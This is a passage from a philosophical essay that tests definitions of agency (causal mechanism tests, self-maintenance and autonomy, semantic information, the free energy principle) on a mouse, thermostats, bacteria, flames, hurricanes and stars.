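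and going left is worth the remaining 0.30. The best choice changes if we change either the ice or the cheese:

| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The difference between the two values is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so only changes that move $p$ or $q$ past one half affect what the mouse should do. If we lowered $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would still be better, and a sensible mouse would not change its behaviour. An experimenter who tried only small changes could therefore fail to detect an agent.

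Kenton and colleagues represent this by giving each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its score $U$. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's policy $\tilde D$, the slipperiness of the ice $\tilde X$ (the number $p$) and the placing of the cheese $\tilde U$ (the number $q$).

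Changing an ordinary variable differs from changing its mechanism. If we pick up the mouse on one trial and put it on the left, we change $X$ and leave the ice as it was. If we roughen the ice for every trial, we change $\tilde X$, and the mouse can find out and adjust. It needs that chance to find out, because a mouse that has learned to go right will still go right on the first trial after someone moves the cheese, even if it is sensitive to consequences.

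The procedure changes one variable and checks whether a second responds, while holding all the others fixed. For the mouse, it finds arrows from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because the policy responds to the ice and to the cheese. These arrows run against the order of events within a trial, in which the choice comes first and the cheese last. This doesn't require backward causation, because the mouse learned about the cheese on earlier trials, just as Wright's cat learned about the door.

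Two further experiments show what the mouse's policy is for. The first makes getting cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by giving it cheese at random. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The second makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, so it has no reason to adjust to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues classify a variable as a decision only if its policy stops responding in this second case.

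The procedure provably identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy for any situation the experimenter sets up. Real mice don't always do this, so the proof is about ideal agents, although we can still learn something about less than ideal ones from the same experiments.

### The stick and the star again

Considering what would happen if an action no longer affected the outcome also works well for Bedau's stick. The stick's position depends on what its backwash does, because if the backwash pushed away from the rock, the stick would float off. But suppose a pump produced the current around the rock, so that the stick's position had no effect on the current. The stick would still stay when the current pushed it towards the rock and leave when the current pushed it away, so it responds to the current whether or not it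 affects the current.

The star should be examined in the same way, because its rate of fusion depends on the effects of fusion. If each reaction released half as much energy, the core would contract and heat up until reactions happened about twice as often, and the star would give off roughly as much light as before. Someone who looked only for behaviour that changes with its effects could conclude that the star had adapted in order to keep shining.

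If another source supplied the core's heat, regardless of how much hydrogen fused there, extra heat would still make the core expand and cool, which would slow fusion. The rate of fusion would still respond to the heat supply even though it no longer affected that supply, so the star fails the test that the mouse passes.

We could also say that the star's policy never changed, because at any given temperature and density the reactions run just as often as before. This is true only if we include temperature and density among our variables. If we recorded only the rate at which the star settles, we would see that rate change but have no variable to explain it. Kenton and colleagues warn that such choices about how much detail to include may affect whether their procedure finds an agent.

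### Rocks, thermostats and trained networks

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as a plug made for the job. Kenton and colleagues don't count the rock as an agent because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room gets cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made the thermostat switch it on when the room got too hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent when taken together with its *creation process*, meaning the selection, design or training that gave a system its policy. By the same reasoning, if a plumber had searched a riverbed for a rock to fit the pipe, the rock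 together with the plumber would also be an agent.

They say the same about neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. If we changed the environment and trained the network again, it would learn a different policy. But once training ends and the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) are fixed, changing the effects of its actions no longer changes its policy. So they count the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the trained network.

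Some networks with fixed weights do seem to adapt, though. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who developed the causal approach further in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, point out that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt. Kefan Song and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Reward Is Enough*. They had language models attempt the same task repeatedly, and before each new attempt showed the model its earlier attempts with a numerical score for each. The answers improved as this record grew, even though the weights stayed fixed.

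Whether such a model has changed its policy depends on how we divide up its history. If we treat the whole record as one input, the model has a single policy throughout, which maps records to new attempts. If we treat each attempt as a separate trial, what the model does on the tenth trial depends on what its actions led to on the first nine, as with the mouse. We could also describe the mouse as having a single policy, since a long enough rule could map everything that ever happens to it to what it does next, and that rule would stay the same while the mouse learned. So a fixed policy doesn't by itself show that a system is insensitive to consequences. We have to say over what period the policy is fixed, and whether the system gets any evidence during that period that the effects of its actions have changed.

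The result also depends on how finely we divide the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a kind of learning program in which one part, the actor, picks actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Their procedure finds two agents with different goals when all the variables are included, but only one agent, which seeks reward, when there are fewer variables. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables chosen. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues conclude more broadly that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

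### What a single cell does when the consequences change

In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), Julius Adler tested whether *E. coli* would swim differently if swimming towards an attractant no longer benefited it. He put a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of bacteria and counted how many had swum into the tube after a fixed time.

Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, rather than the benefit they get from them, using receptors that are separate from the machinery for digesting them. The cells swam towards D-fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose and that they can hardly use at all. Mutants that could no longer use galactose still swam towards it. Some chemicals that the cells use readily, such as glycerol, didn't attract them. Other mutants didn't swim towards particular attractants but still used them normally as food.

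The cell's behaviour stays the same when attractant no longer leads to food, as the evolution experiment with MeAsp also showed. This is also a problem for Wright's first condition. Swimming towards D-fucose doesn't tend to bring a cell food, so on a strict reading the cell can't be swimming there for the sake of food. The same problem arises for a man digging for treasure that nobody buried, since digging in that spot doesn't tend to produce treasure. In both cases we could appeal to a more general tendency. For example, swimming up attractant gradients usually does bring food where *E. coli* lives.

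Other bacteria are an even clearer test, because we can reverse the effect of their movement without changing anything else about it. Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of magnetic particles that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a cell that swims north along it also swims down. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske thought this benefits the bacteria because oxygen is poisonous to them and swimming down takes them away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes the other way, and the local bacteria swim south.

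A southern cell moved to the North Atlantic will still swim south, which now takes it up towards the oxygen that can kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can also send a cell the wrong way. The cell keeps the same policy even though swimming along the field now has the opposite effect, like the thermostat with the rewired heater.

The biology is more complicated than Dretske's version. Many magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen directly, and Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards (2006) found a mostly south-seeking population in a Massachusetts pond. But a cell that corrects its course by sensing oxygen still follows a rule it inherited.

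A single *E. coli* cell satisfies both of Wright's conditions if we choose a more immediate outcome, "more attractant", as G. The cell keeps running in one direction because that run is bringing it more attractant, and it would tumble sooner if the same run were bringing it less. This doesn't require the cell to know anything about food.

*E. coli* doesn't satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the rule that links attractant to tumbling never changes. Biologists often stick a cell to a glass slide by one of its flagella to watch the motor turn. When they add attractant, the motor changes its pattern of turning in the usual way, although the cell isn't going anywhere. If a chamber were rigged so that running lowered the concentration of attractant around the cell and tumbling raised it, *E. coli* would still tumble less whenever attractant rose, even though running lowered it again.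 A mouse facing this kind of reversal for long enough would probably learn to reverse its behaviour.

### What a lineage does when the consequences change

The magnetic bacteria of the two hemispheres already suggest that lineages adapt even when individual cells don't. The equator offers an even better comparison, because the field there is level and swimming along it in either direction leaves a cell at the same depth. *Magnetotactic bacteria at the geomagnetic equator* (Frankel, Blakemore and colleagues, 1981) reports roughly equal numbers of north-seeking and south-seeking cells in mud from Fortaleza, Brazil.

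This is close to what happened to the mouse when its choice stopped affecting its position. Oxygen still kills these bacteria at the equator, but following the field there doesn't take them away from the oxygen, and the population doesn't favour one direction. The lineage therefore seems to pass the check that the star and the stick failed.

Natural populations could differ for other reasons, but Blakemore and Frankel also reported a laboratory experiment. They kept north-seeking bacteria in a magnetic field with its vertical component reversed, so that swimming north led upwards. Within weeks, most of the cells were south-seeking.

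No individual cell has to learn anything for this to happen. Suppose that one cell in a thousand starts out swimming the other way, perhaps because it got its magnetic particles the wrong way round when its parent divided. If such cells now leave $k$ times as many descendants per generation as the rest, the ratio of south-seekers to north-seekers after $n$ generations is

$$r_n = r_0\,k^n.$$

With $k = 2$, the ratio grows from about 1:1,000 to about 1:1 after ten generations. The population's overall policy has changed, although each cell's policy has stayed the same.

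In a lineage of *E. coli*, a response other than chemotaxis also weakened once it stopped being useful. When the bacterium enters a mammal's gut, it gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, found that warming alone makes the cells begin to adjust their gene activity as if oxygen were about to run out. They then grew the bacteria where warming no longer came before a loss of oxygen, and the link between the two responses soon weakened.

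MacDermott and colleagues treat such differences as matters of degree. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts and how well it does afterwards. A lineage of bacteria adapts very slowly compared with a mouse, but not compared with a species of mammal.

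The goal we find for the lineage again depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out the real goal, their procedure will label the causes of that goal as goals instead. Someone who recorded only which way the cells swam and how deep they went would conclude that the lineage was aiming for depth. If they also recorded how many descendants the cells left, they would find that depth was a means to leaving descendants, and the stated outcome would again be fitness.

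### No process chose the star's light

So far as we know, a star's history includes nothing like the selection of bacteria. The effects of shining never influenced whether the star would shine. If sunlight had frozen planets instead of warming them, the same cloud would have produced the same Sun.

Some stars influence later ones by exploding and scattering heavier elements, which end up in the clouds from which new stars form. But the effects of a star's light don't cause its particular way of shining to be passed on to more successors, so there is no lineage to adapt.

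In our universe, the existence of stars doesn't depend on what they lead to, but it could have. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes give rise to new universes with slightly different physical constants. Universes that form many black holes would then have the most offspring. Since large stars can collapse into black holes, most universes would end up with physics that favours such stars. If Smolin were right, the existence of stars would depend partly on their consequences, and a star together with its creation process might pass the test. Even then, the relevant outcome would be black holes, and the star's light would be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. Hardly any physicists accept the proposal, but it shows that if the creation process is included, whether a star passes depends on its past, so an observer couldn't settle the question just by examining the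 star.

### Agency or function

Including the creation process lets the bacterium pass the test, but one objection is that this credits the bacterium with something natural selection did. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* makes this objection to every account that defines agency by goal-directed behaviour. It argues that if natural selection shaped what an organism does, the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does.

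The essay describes behaviour as a rule $B = f(\Gamma)$, where $\Gamma$ is everything the organism senses and $B$ is what it does. For chemotaxis, $f$ is roughly "tumble less when attractant has been rising". The essay's question is why the organism has this $f$ and not another, and its answer is natural selection, which has in effect fixed the organism's responses in advance. The essay compares agency to an expensive new tool that a contractor has no reason to buy when the old ones already do every job. The biologist's old tools are selection, genes and mechanisms.

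If this is right, the test fails to distinguish agency from function. An animal's heart beats as it does because of what beating did for the animal's ancestors, and a flagellar motor turns as it does for a similar reason. Both have functions, and both would pass the test when considered together with the processes that created them, but we don't usually call either an agent.

Kenton and colleagues accept that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and consider this an important insight. If we want to know what a system will tend to bring about, it may not matter much whether its goal-directedness comes from the system itself or from its past. But on this view, the agent is something larger than the bacterium, and not everyone agrees that the larger thing is an agent. Rails, a family of birds, repeatedly evolved flightlessness on the atoll of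 Aldabra. Babcock and McShea count this trend as goal-directed but deny that the lineage had any agency, because the island's ecology directed it from outside. They do assign some agency to the single cell, so their view is almost the reverse of what the causal definition suggests.

One could also reply that selection and the cell explain different things. Selection explains why *E. coli* has this rule, while the attractant and the receptors explain why this cell is swimming left now. An earlier cause doesn't always stop us from attributing behaviour to a later one. The mouse has its policy because of the trials on which it found cheese, but we don't call those trials the real agent.

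The comparison with the mouse is limited because the mouse went through its trials itself. Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that this difference matters, because when an animal learns, what its internal states indicate about the world comes to explain its behaviour. Selection, he thought, explains why a population consists of individuals wired in a certain way, but not why a given individual is wired that way. On his view, a mouse that has learned where the cheese is acts for a reason of its own, and a bacterium doesn't. That seems right about the single cell, given what Adler found.

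*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* considers defending the goal-directed account by counting as agency only behaviour that succeeds in new or uncertain surroundings. Selection can't have shaped a response to something no ancestor met, so success there would have to come from the organism. The essay argues that this restriction makes the account less simple, and proposes instead to define agency as deliberation, the weighing of several goals where selection has left the choice open.

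Part of the essay's argument is that the best response to unreliable information can be *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can work it out in every case. This doesn't establish the essay's conclusion, because even if no algorithm can find the best rule for a bacterium, the rule the bacterium actually follows may be very simple, and a few chemical reactions seem enough to carry it out.

The appeal to novelty is a better argument, but it doesn't clearly support counting *E. coli* as an agent. A cell can climb a gradient whose exact shape no ancestor encountered, but only because a general rule happens to cover the new case. When the attractant's consequences are new, as with MeAsp and D-fucose, the cell still climbs the gradient and gains nothing.

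The objection largely succeeds against the claim that a single bacterium adapts to the consequences of its actions, but it is a much weaker argument for treating the bacterium like the star. A robot lawnmower, a thermostat and a bacterium all have their policies because of the effects of those policies, or of earlier ones like them, and as far as anyone knows that isn't true of a star.

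## Outcomes set by the system's own survival

Suppose a chemist built a working cell from its ingredients. The cell would have no ancestors, so natural selection could not have given it a goal. But it would still need energy and raw materials to keep from eventually falling apart. Some philosophers and biologists think this need is enough to give it a goal. On their view, an observer doesn't have to choose an outcome for the cell or look up its history, because the cell must meet certain conditions to keep existing.

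"It will still exist next week" is a short description of survival that we can write down before we observe a system. But it doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a star, because it is almost certainly true of the Sun as well.

### The definition of 2009

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde first describe an agent loosely as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment. They then turn this description into three conditions.

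*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. Not every system can depend on an observer to draw its boundary, because that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of what happens between it and its surroundings. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for its movements, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. We might look for statistical signs that the agent influences its surroundings more than they influence it, but for most of the way down, a person diving off a cliff moves much like a person who fell. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker requirement, that the agent sometimes *modulates*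 the interaction. If $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of its surroundings, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

$Q$ is the set of conditions under which $S$ and $E$ interact. The equations for $S$ and $E$ have the same form, so the asymmetry between them comes from $\Delta p$, a change that the system makes to some of the conditions in $Q$ over a period $T$. For example, when a diver jumps, the leg muscles change whether there is ground underfoot, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

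*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail. A cell can fail to get enough energy, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The cell's parts keep breaking down, and it lasts only as long as it replaces them. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this gives the cell something it ought to do, whatever anyone else wants from it.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

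| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

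Adler's experiments suggest that *E. coli*'s movement towards aspartate doesn't meet the condition on chemotaxis, because it doesn't depend on the cell's metabolism in this way. But the cell has another receptor, Aer, that responds to how well its energy-producing reactions are running and helps guide it towards oxygen. So *E. coli* probably meets the definition, but through its movement towards oxygen rather than the best-known kind of chemotaxis.

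Self-maintenance alone gives a system only two conditions, existing and not existing. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that nothing can be better or worse for a system unless the system also has *adaptivity*, which means responding to a dangerous trend before the trend destroys it. Suppose $x$ is a cell's store of energy and the cell dies if $x$ falls below $x_{\min}$. An adaptive cell responds differently to rising and falling $x$ while $x$ is still above $x_{\min}$, and it acts to turn a fall into a rise.

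*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) gives the example of bacteria, which usually swim towards sugars and amino acids but swim away when concentrations are high enough to upset the cell's water balance or acidity. A cell that always swam towards higher concentrations would endanger itself.

The final definition combines these ideas. An agent is a self-maintaining organisation that helps to sustain itself by adaptively regulating its interaction with its surroundings.

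### Regulating or merely lasting

A candle flame also sustains the conditions it needs. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, while the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. The philosopher Mark Bickhard contrasts the flame with a bacterium. The flame has only one way of maintaining itself, so it can't switch to doing something else when the wax is running out. A bacterium keeps swimming while conditions are improving and tumbles when they aren't.

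This contrast is helpful but not perfectly sharp. A flame also behaves differently in different conditions, leaning in a draught and shrinking when fuel is scarce. And we can describe the bacterium's switching as one fixed rule.

A hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater. Moist air rises and its water vapour condenses, which releases heat and lowers the pressure at the centre. More air then flows in across the sea, and the stronger wind speeds up evaporation. But the wind also stirs up colder water from below, which can weaken a slow-moving storm. Real hurricanes go mostly where the surrounding winds carry them, whereas an adaptive one would move to warmer water before it weakened.

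Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, classes hurricanes as *dissipative structures*, patterns that last only while energy flows through them. He accepts that such patterns have a rudimentary identity and that a tornado's destructive power is a causal asymmetry. However, he doesn't consider a tornado a full agent. Some thunderstorms have distinct parts that help sustain the whole, but they adapt very little and leave nothing from which another storm could be copied.

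Barandiaran contrasts these with *conservative structures*, such as rocks and planetary systems, which stay together because of the forces between their parts, without any flow of energy. A star has features of both. Gravity holds it together, but it keeps its size only while fusion replaces the energy it gives off.

A star comes uncomfortably close to meeting all three conditions of the 2009 definition. Its gravity gathers it into one body. By swelling or shrinking, it changes the surface through which it loses heat. It can also fail to recover from a disturbance, as a white dwarf does when it explodes. It is even adaptive in a limited way, since it corrects a surplus of heat long before the surplus could destroy it.

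But a star does not counteract the trend that ends its normal life. As the hydrogen in its core runs down, the core contracts and gets hotter, and the star uses up the rest faster. The Sun was about 30% dimmer when it was young because it was using hydrogen more slowly. When *E. coli* runs short of amino acids, by contrast, it slows its use of them by making less of the machinery that builds proteins.

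A star also doesn't replace what it consumes. A cell rebuilds itself with material from outside. Flames at least draw in fresh fuel, and hurricanes draw in warm, moist air, so in this respect both are closer to the cell than the star is.

The star's corrections happen inside it and hardly depend on anything elsewhere. The bacterium regulates its relation to its surroundings, so its behavior has to match them. We can test whether its survival depends on that match.

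### Scrambling the correlations

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a test that works for any physical system, including a rock, a hurricane or a bacterium. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to go on existing. To find out whether a system has any, we would take these steps:

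1. Divide the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, and choose a length of time $\tau$.
2. Choose a *viability function* $V$, a number that represents how far the system still exists.
3. Start with the actual joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of systems and environments, let it run for time $\tau$, and calculate $V$.
4. Go back to the start and pair the same systems with the same environments at random, which replaces $p(x,y)$ with $p(x)\,p(y)$. Let this run for time $\tau$ and calculate $V$ again.
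5. Subtract the scrambled value from the actual one:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

As an illustration, suppose food is equally likely to be at either end of a chamber, and 80% of the cells are heading for the correct end. Cells that reach the food have a 90% chance of being alive the next day, and cells that miss it have a 30% chance. If viability is the probability of being alive, then

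$$V_{\text{actual}} = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$
$$V_{\text{scrambled}} = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The match between heading and food therefore raises the probability of survival by 0.18. Mutants that head the wrong way 80% of the time have headings that carry just as much information about the food, about 0.28 bits, but only 42% of them survive, so $\Delta V$ is −0.18. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that such mutants behave "pathologically".

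Scrambling removes only the match between the cells and the food, without changing the cells, the food or the laws of physics. It is similar to comparing a bacterium with its blind copy, but it also applies to a star and doesn't require us to decide first whether gravity is steering anything.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability by how low the entropy of its possible states is. By one estimate they cite, only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms makes a living cell. High entropy spreads the system's probability over so many arrangements that it is unlikely to be in a living one. But low entropy isn't sufficient for survival, because a person who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy and so might lose no viability on this measure.

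We can also scramble only part of the information. One of their examples is a simulated agent in the middle of five places, with exact information about which of them contains food. That information amounts to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food in its own place or the places next to it immediately, so it makes no difference which of those three has the food. Keeping only the distinction between "near", "far left" and "far right" takes

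$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 \;-\; 2 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits},$$

and the agent survives just as well. So only about 60% of its information is meaningful in their sense.

### Which systems lose by it

Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that if we swap rocks between fields, they will last about as long as before. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm sea and cool air will be much the same an hour later. But birds that have stored food in one forest are more likely to die within a year if we move them to another, because what they remember no longer matches where the food is.

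By this test, the star is like the rock. If the Sun changed places with a similar star elsewhere in the galaxy, neither would burn for noticeably longer or shorter. A swap would also leave a flame unaffected if every candle had plenty of wax and stood in still air.

These results depend on the timescale and surroundings we choose. We considered the hurricane over an hour and the bird over a year, and we moved the hurricane only to surroundings that suited it. Over a week, and with places on land included, many displaced hurricanes would dissipate sooner than if they had not been moved. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measure depends on the timescale, the starting distribution and the way we divide the world.

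They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent, and that we might find agents by searching for the choices that maximize this measure. But such a search could pick out rocks. Suppose half the rocks in a collection are soft and lie in dry caves, while the other half are hard and lie in rivers. Over a thousand years, 90% of soft rocks survive in a cave but only 10% in a river, and 90% of hard rocks survive in either. Scrambling puts half the soft rocks in rivers, and overall survival falls from 90% to 70%. That is a slightly larger drop than the cells had, although the rocks do nothing with the information.

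Another version of the measure, for information that a system picks up as it goes along, suits a bacterium better, since its memory is so short. This version scrambles the *transfer entropy*,

$$I(X_{t+1};\, Y_t \mid X_t),$$

which is how much the environment now tells us about the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. The sorted rocks score zero, because a rock's hardness already tells us where it lies.

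However, this version can give a flame a high score. Suppose half of a set of candles are sheltered and never go out, while the rest stand in a draught that puts out half of those still burning every minute. After ten minutes, just over 50% of all the flames are still burning. Full scrambling replaces the effect of each flame's own surroundings with the average effect, so every flame has a 75% chance of lasting each minute, and only about 6% last all ten. Scrambling greatly shortens the flames' existence, even though they did nothing to find or keep their shelter.

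One remedy is to scramble only the information that guides what the system does. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues did this in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), using simulated foragers that searched a flat world for food. Each forager burned fuel at a constant rate and died when the fuel ran out. It could detect food within a distance $R$ and collect it within a shorter distance $r$. The researchers added noise to the forager's sensor, so its heading towards food could be off by up to a certain angle. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

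A little noise made almost no difference to how long the foragers lived. A forager that detects food at distance $R$ still collects it if it passes within $r$, so its heading can be off by up to $\arcsin(r/R)$ on either side. Beyond that angle it starts to miss, and its expected lifetime falls steeply. If it can detect food twice as far away as it can reach, it can be off by up to 30 degrees either way. It then needs only to pick the right sixth of a full circle, which takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, each time it detects food, and more precision barely extends its life. This threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, or on whether it searched by random walk or in straight lines.

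Scrambling only the sensor would solve the problem with the candles, since a flame has no sensor to scramble. But we would then have to know which part of a system is its sensor, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert considered it an advantage of their framework that it doesn't require this knowledge.

The forager's world also affects how much it loses. With a completely useless sensor, its expected lifetime is

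$$V(0) = \frac{s_0/\mu}{1 - v/v^*},$$

where $s_0$ is its starting fuel, $\mu$ the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ its speed and $v^*$ the speed at which it finds food as fast as it uses it. At half that speed, a blind forager lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last, and as $v$ approaches $v^*$ it becomes practically immortal. Where food is plentiful enough, scrambling therefore costs very little, even for a forager that would steer well if it had to. A bacterium in a well-stirred flask of broth is in much the same position.

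Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that the system's own dynamics define it, unlike a utility function that someone supplies from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, by contrast, say that the scientist chooses their viability function, and they seem right. The forager's lifetime follows from the rules of the simulation, but the programmers decided that an empty fuel store counts as death. Still, choosing a viability function is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function, because a viability function has to apply to every physical system, and a system usually has to survive to achieve anything else.

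Survival and fitness sometimes conflict. Some *E. coli* cells burst to release colicin, a toxin that kills competing bacteria, and this can benefit relatives that are immune to it. Natural selection explains why a cell would do this, but the cell's own survival doesn't.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed the *free energy principle*, a more general connection between persisting and having information about the world. It applies to systems with a boundary, known as a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside passes. According to the principle, if such a system persists, we can describe its inside as if it modelled the outside, and its actions as if they kept the system in the states this model predicts.

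Let $s$ be the state of the part of the boundary that the outside affects, and $\eta$ the state of the outside. We treat the system's internal state as standing for a belief $q(\eta)$ about the outside. The *variational free energy* is

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s)\big).$$

The term $-\ln p(s)$, called surprise, is large when $s$ is unusual for this kind of system. The other term, which is never negative, measures how far the belief is from the best one that $s$ allows. A system can therefore lower $F$ by improving its beliefs or by acting to reach more usual states. For example, a fish keeps its surprise low by staying in water.

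A stone also persists and has a boundary. The sun warms its inside, so we can call its inner temperature an estimate of the conditions outside. Critics argue that we learn little about agents from a principle that covers this case. Horibe and Suzuki note that the principle lets an observer describe even a simple feedback device as drawing inferences from a model, although the model may be part of the observer's description rather than the device.

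It is also hard to use the principle to specify an outcome in advance. If the expected states are just the ones the system is usually in, we have inferred the goal from the behaviour. A star usually shines, so shining counts as unsurprising for it. For a bacterium, we can check separately which states keep it alive, but this check comes from biology and not from the formula for $F$.

Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues replied in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that the cases differ in how far into the future the model extends. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam come to swing in step, so the state of each reflects the state of the other. But the model we would ascribe to a clock doesn't cover the later consequences of different actions. Organisms, they argue, have models that extend further ahead, so they can act on what is likely to happen.

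Grading systems by depth seems better than putting stones and people in one class, but it probably puts *E. coli* much nearer to clocks than to us. The cell compares present conditions with those a few seconds ago, and nothing suggests that it compares the likely results of running and tumbling before doing either. It also prepares for a loss of oxygen when the temperature rises. That response covers a longer span of time, but as far as we know it is fixed too. Depth can separate agents from other things only if we can tell whether a model is in the system or just in our description of it.

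### Attempts at a formal account

In 2016, Simon McGregor objected to the 2009 definition, as Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) report in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. He thought the definition was phenomenological (roughly, that it describes how agency appears to us) and hard to put into mathematics. He preferred to ask when an observer can usefully interpret a system as an agent. The equations for $S$ and $E$ don't really answer him, because they leave open which changes count as modulation and contain no norm.

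Ohmura and colleagues object to McGregor's alternative because predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act. They drop the requirement that a system define its own boundary and ask how an act can begin inside the system. In their model, feedback control drives the system's parts towards a relation between large-scale quantities that can be calculated from the state of the parts. An index determines which relation is the current target, and the sequence of indices follows its own law, which the laws of the parts do not determine.

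This describes switching between goals quite well. But any real system has to store the index in some physical part, and a complete description of the parts would include it, so it is harder to see how the index could be exempt from the laws that govern the parts. The model is also meant more for people than for bacteria. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the cause of one's own acts. *E. coli* probably belongs at the lowest level.

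Horibe and Suzuki cover simple systems in more detail. They require a loop in which the system condenses its microscopic details into a few large-scale variables, and those variables then constrain the details. A rolling stone has neither part of this loop. A Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that move a valve, has the constraint but doesn't condense any information. A bacterium has both parts. Trained neural networks may too, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because people set their objectives.

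A star seems to have this loop. Its pressure summarizes the motion of its particles as one quantity at each depth, that quantity governs how the layers move, and nobody set an objective for it. Horibe and Suzuki also say that an agent anticipates a future state and corrects its course when the actual state differs. But in their formula the anticipated state is the next value given by the system's large-scale rule, and the equations for a star's interior also give a next value.

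They suggest identifying genuine cases by changing the environment and checking whether the system reorganises itself in ways that no fixed description of its goal would predict. Their evidence includes the *E. coli* whose early response to oxygen loss weakened, and fruit flies whose visual system degenerated over 1,400 generations in the dark. Both changes occurred in lineages, so these experiments don't show whether a single bacterium would pass the test.

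## What information steering requires

A rule inherited from earlier generations can help a bacterium only if something about its surroundings reaches its flagella. The respondent who proposed the teleological test listed four things that any agent-like behaviour needs:

1. some information about the world, at least about the immediate surroundings;
2. information about how the system's actions affect the world;
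3. a way of using this information to choose actions that make the outcome more likely than chance;
4. a tendency to carry out those actions.

The information doesn't have to come from experience or reasoning. The respondent allowed it to be built in, and gave bacteria as an example.

In *E. coli*, the receptors supply the first ingredient. The second is harder to find, because as far as we know nothing in the cell represents the effect of running. But the rule "tumble less when attractant has been rising" works only because a running cell roughly keeps its heading, so a rise is likely to continue. This assumption is built into the rule. A magnetic bacterium relies on a similar built-in assumption, which is false when it is in the wrong hemisphere.

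Biologists can separate some of these ingredients by removing genes. A strain without CheY, the protein that triggers tumbling, has working motors and still detects attractant with its receptors. But it can't tumble, so the information never affects where it goes.

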